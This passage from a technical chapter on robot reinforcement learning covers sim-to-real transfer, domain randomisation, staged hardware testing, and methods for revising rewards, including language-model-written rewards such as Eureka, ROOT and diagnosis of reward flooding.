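Here δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same outcome of a step. Suppose the engineer will tolerate a disagreement, ε, of 10% of the maximum return. With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 10, so ε is 1 and δ must be below 1%. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, so ε is 10 and δ must be below 0.1%.

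These numbers are not much use for a robot. If the simulator and reality are both deterministic and put a foot in positions a hundredth of a millimetre apart, δ has its highest value, 1. But the formula does show how errors build up over a long horizon. Lowering γ limits this build-up, but also makes later falls count less.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

In practice, reducing this loss of reward starts with measuring the robot. *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots* (Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a simulated Franka Panda arm whose policy directly sets the torque of all seven joints. Accurate physics matters more in this setup because there is no PD controller to correct small errors.

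They slowly increased the torque on each joint until it moved, which took between 0.23 and 0.88 newton-metres depending on the joint and direction. They also adjusted the compensation for gravity by hand. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best candidates, then searched for the friction and inertia parameters p that minimised

E(p) = Σ |simulated position at time t − measured position at time t|

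Calibration raised the parameter that sets the size of the moving friction by a factor of 1.9 to 6.2, depending on the joint, and changed the inertia values by up to 37%. Bargellini and colleagues then varied friction by ±10% and inertia by ±5% during training. A ±10% range around the uncalibrated friction values would not have included the fitted value for any joint.

A good fit doesn't prove that the parameters are right. A joint that lags behind its target may have high friction or a weak motor, and one slow movement isn't enough to tell which. It is safer to record both fast and slow movements and keep some out of the fit for testing.

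The calibrated arm reached random targets on hardware, with small deviations. Bargellini and colleagues show this with plots for four targets rather than a success rate, so it is hard to say how much the calibration improved reliability.

### Motors, delays and controller gains

For legged robots, the motors are often the worst-modelled part of the simulation. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes 2018 work on a quadruped in which varying the simulated physics was not enough for the policy to transfer. It transferred only after the researchers improved the motor model and limited the variation to what remained uncertain. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) also reports significant trouble on a real quadruped until its developers added an actuator network, a small network that predicts how the motors respond to commands.

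Delays matter because the robot keeps moving while a command is on its way. If a knee's target moves at 5 radians per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds leaves it 0.1 radian out of date. The resulting torque error increases with the joint's stiffness.

The PD controller's gains also affect transfer, and calibration can hide this effect. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) used smooth back-and-forth movements to fit a separate simulator to a Franka arm at each gain setting in a grid. They then trained reaching policies in each simulator and ran them on the arm, with 30 rollouts per setting.

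Stiff, heavily damped gains gave the best fit, with less than a tenth of the error of other settings, but they transferred worst. The arm often oscillated rapidly, even when training had varied the physics by up to 10%. The controller was stable when it followed smooth commands, so the oscillation came from the interaction between the policy and the controller.

Bronars and colleagues suggest that stiff, damped joints hide friction and flexing during calibration, then respond to small errors with large torques once a policy controls the robot. An error of 0.01 radian produces 1.5 newton-metres of torque at a stiffness of 150 but 0.2 at a stiffness of 20. Sending commands less often also helped, reducing the share of rollouts with jitter from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at 10, with the biggest improvement between 50 and 20.

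In simulation, RL produced working policies at every combination of extreme gains, including for a walking G1, so engineers can usually choose gains that transfer well to the robot without making the task unlearnable. However, the hardware evidence comes only from an arm reaching through free space, and a legged robot may need more stiffness or faster commands to catch itself.

### Randomising what remains uncertain

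No amount of measurement will reveal the friction of a floor that the robot has yet to step on. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulator during training. If ξ stands for all the uncertain quantities and p(ξ) is the distribution that the engineer chooses for them, the objective becomes

J_DR(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

The program draws a new ξ for each simulated robot or episode, so it doesn't need to run every policy in every simulator. The average over thousands of rollouts estimates J_DR. A policy that exploits an error in one version of the physics gains little if the trick fails in most of the others. Randomisation can't help with an error that all versions share, such as a missing torque limit.

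*MorFiC* (2026) gives typical settings for a quadruped. Its training program draws the ground friction from between 0.5 and 1.25, delays actions by up to six time steps and adds sensor noise. Every 15 seconds it also pushes the robot, changing its horizontal speed by up to 1 metre per second, enough to stop the robot as it walks. Seo and colleagues also vary the PD gains and the robot's mass.

Developers often find out what is missing from this list when the robot fails on hardware. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid learned to walk with stiff ankles, which was harmless in simulation. On real ground, it frequently stumbled when its foot landed at an unexpected angle. The developers then added random bumps to the simulated terrain, with a new height every 10 centimetres.

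### What randomisation costs

Suppose that with a brisk gait, the walking robot earns 1,200 on a floor with good grip but falls early on a slippery one and earns 120. With a cautious gait of short steps, it earns 1,050 on both.

| Slippery floors in training | Average for the brisk gait | Average for the cautious gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 10% | 1,092 | 1,050 |
| 20% | 984 | 1,050 |

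Domain randomisation maximises the average reward rather than the worst case, so the resulting gait depends on how often the simulated floor is slippery. If 20% of floors are slippery, optimisation produces a cautious gait, which scores 150 points less than the brisk one whenever the real floor has good grip. At 10%, the brisk gait still has the higher average despite the falls. The range of simulated conditions and their probabilities are therefore part of the objective, much like the reward weights.

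*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges of variation on a humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium one and 0.27 with a wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning barely changed. The medium range had been tuned for this robot, which gave it an advantage, but the result still suggests that too little variation can harm performance as much as too much.

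Learning also slows down, because each return now depends on the randomly drawn conditions as well as on the policy. When 20% of floors are slippery, the floor alone gives the brisk gait's returns a standard deviation of 432. An evolution strategy can cancel part of this noise by testing both members of each pair on the same floor. Another remedy is to start with easy conditions, as *HuMBLE* did by training on flat ground first. Bargellini and colleagues found that wider ranges than theirs made training unstable.

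A policy that can tell which conditions it faces doesn't have to compromise as much. Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, trained one policy to fly six-rotor drones with widely varying weights and rotor positions. They tested it on 1,024 simulated drones:

| Policy | Drones that completed the course |
|---|---|
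| Separate policy for each drone | 98% |
| One policy, given a description of the drone | 85% |
| One policy, without the description | 38% |

The policy without the description had a memory, so it could in principle have worked out what kind of drone it was flying, but that was clearly not enough for such different drones. Inferring the physics from recent readings also has limits on legged robots. *Beyond Domain Randomization* reports that RMA, a method that does this, became conservative when the range was wide. With a 15-kilogram load, it kept its balance but tracked its commands less accurately and used more power.

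### A softer reward for hardware

Konstantaropoulos and colleagues also changed the reward for the policy they flew on real drones. Most terms have the form a × exp(−b × error²), like the speed term in the walking example:

| Term | Reward for simulation only | Reward for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 exp(−5e²) + 6 exp(−12e²) | 3 exp(−3e²) + 4 exp(−6e²) |
| Velocity | 2 exp(−10e²) | 2 exp(−5e²) |
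| Rotation rate | exp(−0.5e²) | exp(−0.3e²) |
| Penalty on change in action | 0.1 × size of change | 0.5 × size of change |

They also reduced an extra bonus for flying steadily near the target, from at most 24.75 points per step to 10.75.

Reducing the position error from 10 to 5 centimetres gains 0.61 points per step from the simulation-only position term and 0.24 from the hardware one. The hardware reward also penalises the same change in action five times as heavily. If only these two terms are counted, a policy trained on the hardware reward should accept about a thirteenth as much jerkiness for the same 5-centimetre improvement. That makes sense if some of the measured error is sensor noise, which the drone would otherwise try to correct.

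Konstantaropoulos and colleagues added sensor noise and delay during training and flew the policy on three real drones without further adjustment. The average position errors were 13, 15 and 21 centimetres, compared with about 8 centimetres in the simulated test. This difference doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap alone, because the simulated test used the sharper reward, many more drones and no noise or delay. The team found the softer reward important for reliable flight, but its effect can't be separated from that of the noise and delay in these figures.

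The softer reward deliberately asks for less precision, so its total score can't be compared with the old one. Position error in metres can.

### Testing in stages

Each test should be cheap enough to fail before the next one puts more at risk:

1. Run the policy in the training simulator with friction, delays and masses outside the training range.
2. Run it in a different physics engine, which is unlikely to have all the same flaws. Bargellini and colleagues trained in MuJoCo and tested in Gazebo before using the arm.
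3. Suspend the robot from a safety line, send gentle commands, and compare its joint angles and torques with the simulator's.
4. Let it walk on a flat floor with good grip, using the same commands as in simulation.
5. Add harder surfaces one at a time.

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, show how informative the last two steps can be. They trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped with PPO for 250 million simulated steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They trained one policy with floor friction between 0.6 and 1.0 and another with friction fixed at 1.0, and varied the robot's body for both.

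On carpet, the two policies were hard to tell apart. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. This is weak evidence on its own. If the policies were equally good, all three falls would occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. Naik and colleagues alternated the policies between trials so that changes in the wet surface would affect both.

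They then tested three policies in a hall that imitates the surface of the moon. The policy trained without any randomisation walked well on flat ground but fell in 9 of 10 trials when walking across the side of a slope. The varied-friction policy, which had not trained on slopes either, sometimes made it across. The third policy, trained for about 15 minutes on slopes of up to 20 degrees, either crossed or stopped halfway, which a count of falls alone would not have shown. Naik and colleagues suspect that it had learned to stop to avoid the penalty for falling.

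Data from a failed test can improve the simulator as well as the policy. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution p(ξ) until simulated movements match recorded ones, and BayRn, which uses Bayesian optimisation to find the distribution whose policies earn the highest return on the robot. If neither method recovers the lost reward, the policy can continue training on the robot.

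Policies for walking on firm ground and reaching through free space now transfer fairly reliably, partly because rigid bodies are easy to simulate. Tasks that depend on the details of contact are harder, and Bronars and colleagues cite a review that ranks contact and friction among the most difficult things to transfer. Naik and colleagues note that simulators may not model tasks with non-rigid objects well enough. For a robot handling cables, cloth or soft fruit, a high simulated return is still poor evidence that the policy will work.

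## Revising the reward after a training run

When tests show that the reward is at fault, the engineer changes it and trains again. This is normal. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 92% of practitioners tuned their rewards by hand and 89% reported suboptimal ones. Each round of revision has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Watch its rollouts.
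3. Score it with a measure of the task that is not part of the reward.
4. Change the reward and train a new policy.

Suppose the walking robot shuffles on its knees. The engineer adds a penalty for knee contact and retrains, and the robot hops on one leg. The engineer then adds a reward for alternating steps and retrains again, and so on.

### A search in which every evaluation is a training run

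This outer loop is itself a black-box search. Let w stand for everything the engineer can change in the reward, and let M be the task measure, such as the distance covered while only the feet touch the ground. The engineer is looking for a w with a high value of

F(w) = M(policy trained on reward w)

F has no usable derivative, because a small change in a weight can switch the best policy from one behaviour to another. In the walking example, walking gets more reward than standing still until the effort weight reaches about 3.5 times its original value. Beyond that, the best policy is to stand still, and the distance covered drops from 20 metres to zero.

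Each value of F is also expensive. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, let a language model revise the training of four simulated robots on 19 tasks. It could use up to three training runs per task, each starting from an untrained network, with up to 3,000 PPO iterations per run. In every iteration, 4,096 simulated robots took 24 steps each, so the limit per task was

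9,000 × 4,096 × 24 = 884,736,000 steps

At 50 steps a second, that is 205 days of movement. This is feasible in simulation, where it would take about 40 minutes on one graphics card at the speed of Naik and colleagues' quadruped training. But it is enough for only three evaluations of F, and a finite-difference gradient for a reward with eight weights would need nine, not counting repeats with other seeds.

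With so few evaluations, each one has to provide more information than a single number. An engineer gets that information by watching the robot and working out which reward term caused the problem. Language models can now do part of that job, because they can read reward code, training curves and, in some cases, video.

### Language to Rewards and Eureka

In *Language to Rewards* (2023), a language model turned a written instruction into parameters for a reward function, and a run-time planner then found the movements. This avoids training because the planner can use a new reward immediately.

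Eureka (2023) had GPT-4 write the reward code. It trained a policy on each candidate, gave the model statistics from the training runs, and asked for improved versions. According to Kumar (2026) in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts in 24 of 29 simulated environments (83%), including one where a robot hand spins a pen. A successor, DrEureka, also had the model set up the domain randomisation.

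That result showed that language models could write useful rewards, but it is now mostly of historical interest. The benchmarks also came with ready-made task measures, so Eureka did not have to define success. Its approach has done less well in later comparisons on tasks that require a particular style of movement. In Li and colleagues' study, 57 people rated videos of the trained robots from 1 to 5, and a Eureka-style loop with a 2026 model averaged only 2.10. However, that loop trained just four candidates per task, a much narrower search than the original.

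Kumar replaces both the reward function and the training with a language model that uses images from a failed episode to rewrite the robot's control program. Each evaluation therefore takes one episode instead of a training run. The resulting programs succeeded every time on two simulated arm tasks and 91% of the time on a third. Kumar expects this method to suit quick adaptation, and large-scale RL to perform better where it is feasible.

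### A tree of past rewards

Training statistics can look fine while the robot moves badly. Sadikoglu and colleagues give the example of a quadruped that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It still earns a high reward for moving forward.

Their system, ROOT, stores every attempt in a tree. Each node holds the reward code, the trained policy, its statistics and a description of its behaviour, and each branch is a revision of the node above it. One round works as follows:

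1. A language model reads the tree and proposes a reward to revise and a change to make. A second prompt criticises the proposal, and a third settles on a plan.
2. The model writes the new reward, and PPO trains a fresh policy on it for 20 to 98 million steps, depending on the simulator and task.
3. A video-language model watches the rollouts from several angles and describes what still differs from the request.
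4. The program adds the result to the tree, even if the change made things worse.

If a revision fails, the search can go back to an earlier reward that partly worked.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated tasks. Two required only speed, and the other five required a particular gait. For those five, the table shows a gait score computed from the simulator's data and a rating from 1 to 5 by a separate panel of video-language models. LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between movements, ran here without its usual handwritten reward.

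| Task | Eureka, gait score | LAPP, gait score | ROOT, gait score | LAPP, video rating | ROOT, video rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped trots | 79.6% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 3.94 | 4.67 |
| Quadruped paces | 74.9% | 7.5% | 78.4% | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Quadruped canters | 0.8% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 3.22 | 3.61 |
| "Ant" crawls sideways like a crab | 1.8% | 31.2% | 47.7% | 3.39 | 4.44 |
| "Ant" creeps like a spider | 1.0% | 54.4% | 35.5% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

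ROOT is the most consistent of the three. Human judges compared it with the other methods on the last three tasks and preferred it in 51% to 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. That lead is modest given that some of the Eureka policies it was compared with had gait scores below 2%.

On the same three tasks, removing the record of past attempts lowered ROOT's average gait score from 51.2% to 10.7%, and also removing the video feedback lowered it to 1.9%. The first drop is large enough to suggest that keeping a record of failures helps. But the published error bars show only how much one selected policy varies between rollouts, not how much the result would vary if the whole search were repeated.

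People also supplied some of the reward's structure. For trotting and pacing, the prompt required terms for body orientation, body height, time with the feet in the air, the timing of foot contacts and the spacing of the feet. The resulting trot transferred to a real Unitree Go2. Over seven or eight trials per controller, its rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller or an RL policy trained on a hand-designed reward.

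### When the target movement is at fault

Sometimes the reward is for a movement that the robot can hardly perform. The system of Li and colleagues first generates a reference motion and rewards the policy for following it. After each training run, the language model can revise the motion, the reward or both.

For a high-stepping walk, the first reference had the quadruped lift two diagonally opposite legs at a time. Its rear legs buckled in the rollouts. The model changed the reference to lift one leg at a time and shift the body's weight between steps, which still fitted the request. The system revised the motion in 11 of the 19 tasks.

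The average rating rose from 3.60 after the first training run to 3.97 at the end. Some of that gain could be luck, because the system retrained only the policies it judged to have failed. Rerunning the failures without revising the reward would also tend to raise the average, and none of the methods in the comparison did that.

### Diagnosing common mistakes

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. They looked at rewards that a language model had written in one attempt and found three kinds of mistake:

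- Reward flooding, where small payments at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One reward paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time.
- Misunderstanding the program, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.
- Weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small to guide learning. This was rarer.

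Their program does a short training run and applies simple rules to the results. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it prompts the model for a new version, with a warning about possible reward hacking.

Most of the tests used small grid worlds instead of robots. In one, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In another, it had to find its way through a corridor with a locked room. The table gives average success rates over nine or ten seeds:

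| What the language model received | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Feedback with the success rate and reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a diagnosis of its own reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list seems to account for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues gave three language models the full interface description and the list before the models' first attempt. Later revision then helped in some cases, but none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With the same budget, a search without any diagnosis did about as well. It tried two candidates, had the model revise the better one twice from its scores alone, and trained fully on the best reward it had found. Warning the model about known mistakes before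 it writes anything therefore makes sense, and it requires no training runs.

The diagnosis failed on walking tasks. The standard simulated runners have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a reward of about 2,000. The program reported reward hacking every time, and the model then removed reward terms that had been helping. A rule based on the trend in the return stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' walking.

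### Pruning misleading terms

A reward term can seem relevant to the task and still harm training. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples with simulated robot hands. When a language model wrote a reward that included the speed of a pot that two hands had to lift, training collapsed. When it included how far a pair of scissors was open, the hands held the scissors slightly open and collected reward at every step without finishing the task.

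To find misleading reward terms in advance, Yang and colleagues varied the terms' weights at random on 14 tasks, trained a policy on each version of the reward and recorded how well it did. From these results and the recorded movements, they estimated a graph of which quantities influence success. For a new task, the language model receives the graph and sets the weights of misleading terms to zero.

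On six new tasks, this approach did about as well as methods that revise their rewards over several rounds. For example, it succeeded 87% of the time at lifting with both hands. Each round it avoids would take about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. Performance fell when the language model generated its own graph instead of using the one from the experiments, which is good evidence that the experiments were useful.

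This saves less training than "zero rounds" implies, because the model still writes 16 candidate rewards per task, and they can only be evaluated by training on them. The experiments on the first 14 tasks also take many training runs, which are worthwhile only if enough similar tasks follow. Sometimes a term can be changed instead of deleted. For example, a potential-based version of the scissors reward would reward the robot for opening the scissors but not for holding them still.

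### Learning the reward from comparisons or video

Some qualities are easier to judge than to write as code. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, asked a language model to compare pairs of quadruped movements, recorded as numbers, on three separate questions: which followed the commanded speed better, which was more stable and which was smoother. They trained a network to give each state s a score q(s) that agreed with these answers, then rewarded the change in score:

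r = q(s′) − q(s)

This reward consists entirely of a potential-based bonus without the discount factor. Its undiscounted sum would depend only on the first and last states. With γ = 0.99, a long episode's return is a constant plus 1% of the discounted sum of the scores, so the states in between affect the return only because of discounting.

In simulation, the policies followed the commanded velocity at least as well as those trained on an expert's ten-term reward, on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. This is weaker evidence about smoothness, which the comparison didn't measure directly. Chen and colleagues still chose the weights of the three scores by hand, and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles.

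Other reward models score camera images. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on videos from 24 sources. They used time as a rough label for progress, so a frame halfway through a successful video counts as 50%. They built three versions: one estimates progress from 0 to 1, one judges whether the task is complete, and one compares two frames and gives +1 or −1 depending on which is closer to the goal.

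They then used each version as the reward for improving a pretrained policy on simulated arm tasks:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Comparison | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The sum did worse than each signal alone, and slightly worse than no training, possibly because the signals differ in scale. A single changed verdict moves the comparison signal by 2 points, while one level of progress is worth 0.1, so the comparison can outweigh the other signals. The comparison signal also ignores the size of a movement. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, an arm that advances in three small moves and returns to its starting point in one large one would earn +2 per cycle without making progress.

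These differences are small, however. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, and the standard deviations over five evaluation seeds were mostly around 2 points. The experiment gives no reason to expect that adding signals together helps, but it does not prove that it hurts.

The progress scores were more clearly useful on real robots, where the researchers used them to choose which of 60 recorded rollouts per task the policy should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of a box. Using scores from the same vision-language model without the extra training raised success on the tissue task to 95% but lowered it on the drawer task to 18%.

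### Repairing a reward with preferences

If a reward is mostly right, it may be cheaper to correct it than to learn a new one. The repair method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in October 2025 keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and shows a person its rollouts next to those of a reference policy. It assumes that the person prefers rollout A to rollout B with probability

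1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the return under the repaired reward, and it adjusts g to make the person's actual choices likely.

The robot earns 1,400 points for sliding on its hips and 1,200 for walking. With returns counted in hundreds, the written reward implies only a 12% chance that a person prefers the walk. If g subtracts 0.4 for every step on the hips, the slide earns 1,000 and the chance rises to 88%. Adding 0.4 to every step of the walk would fit a preference for walking equally well, but it would also reward any flaws in the reference gait. The method therefore favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour, and tries to leave g at zero where the written reward already ranks behaviours as the person does.

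On four simulated tasks, including the motorway where cars blocked the slip road, the method matched or beat the alternatives with the preferences available. It worked even when the reference policy was poor. However, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with preferences from real people. None of the tasks involved a robot, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a similar method that helped with robotic manipulation. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repaired reward could still be exploited.

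### Faults that a new reward cannot fix

The outer loop can add a missing term, remove a harmful one or change a weight, but it wastes training runs when the problem is not in the reward. On a simulated hopper, Wang and colleagues got a return of 525 after revising the reward several times. Training with the standard reward for the same total number of episodes gave 882. Running the reference-run test first would help catch such cases.

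The loop also depends on an accurate task measure. In the ROOT comparison, LAPP's trotting policy got 3.94 out of 5 from the video judges but a gait score of 0.0%. A search that selected policies by the judges' scores would have kept it. The theorems on reward hacking apply to the task measure as well as to the written reward.

Revising the reward over a few dozen training runs optimises the measure much less than millions of simulated steps optimise the reward, so the robot is less likely to exploit the measure. This protection is lost if the measure becomes part of the reward. A language model given the code that computes "distance covered with only the feet on the ground" may well add it to the reward as a term, and PPO will then optimise it directly. A robot that hops on one leg would score well on both the measure and the reward. The engineer then needs another measure that the model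 has not been given, or has to watch the robot again.

### When a lucky seed chooses the reward

Even with a perfect measure of policy performance, comparisons between rewards are noisy, because training with the same reward but different seeds produces different policies. Suppose one reward leads to an average success rate of 80% and another to 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. After one training run each, the worse reward looks better 36% of the time. With five seeds each, this happens 21% of the time, and with 25 seeds each, it happens 4% of the time.

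Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reward matters compared with the seed. For each of four tasks, they trained on every combination of five rewards and five seeds and divided up the variation in the results:

| Task | Due to the reward | Due to the seed | Due to the combination and other noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Corridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Simulated arm reaches a target | 19% | 23% | 57% |
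| Simulated hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The estimates are rough, and the reward's share for the hopper could be anywhere from 0% to 63%. Still, they suggest that one training run gives much more information about a reward in the grid world than on the hopper.

Trying more rewards makes the problem worse. If 16 rewards all have a true average of 70% and the same 10-point spread, the best of them will score about 88% in a single round. A language model that receives this result may then base its next revisions on a reward term that had no effect. Training new policies on the best few rewards with new seeds, and comparing only the new scores, corrects for this. With three finalists and five seeds each, it takes 15 more training runs. The original Eureka experiments included extra runs of this kind after the search.
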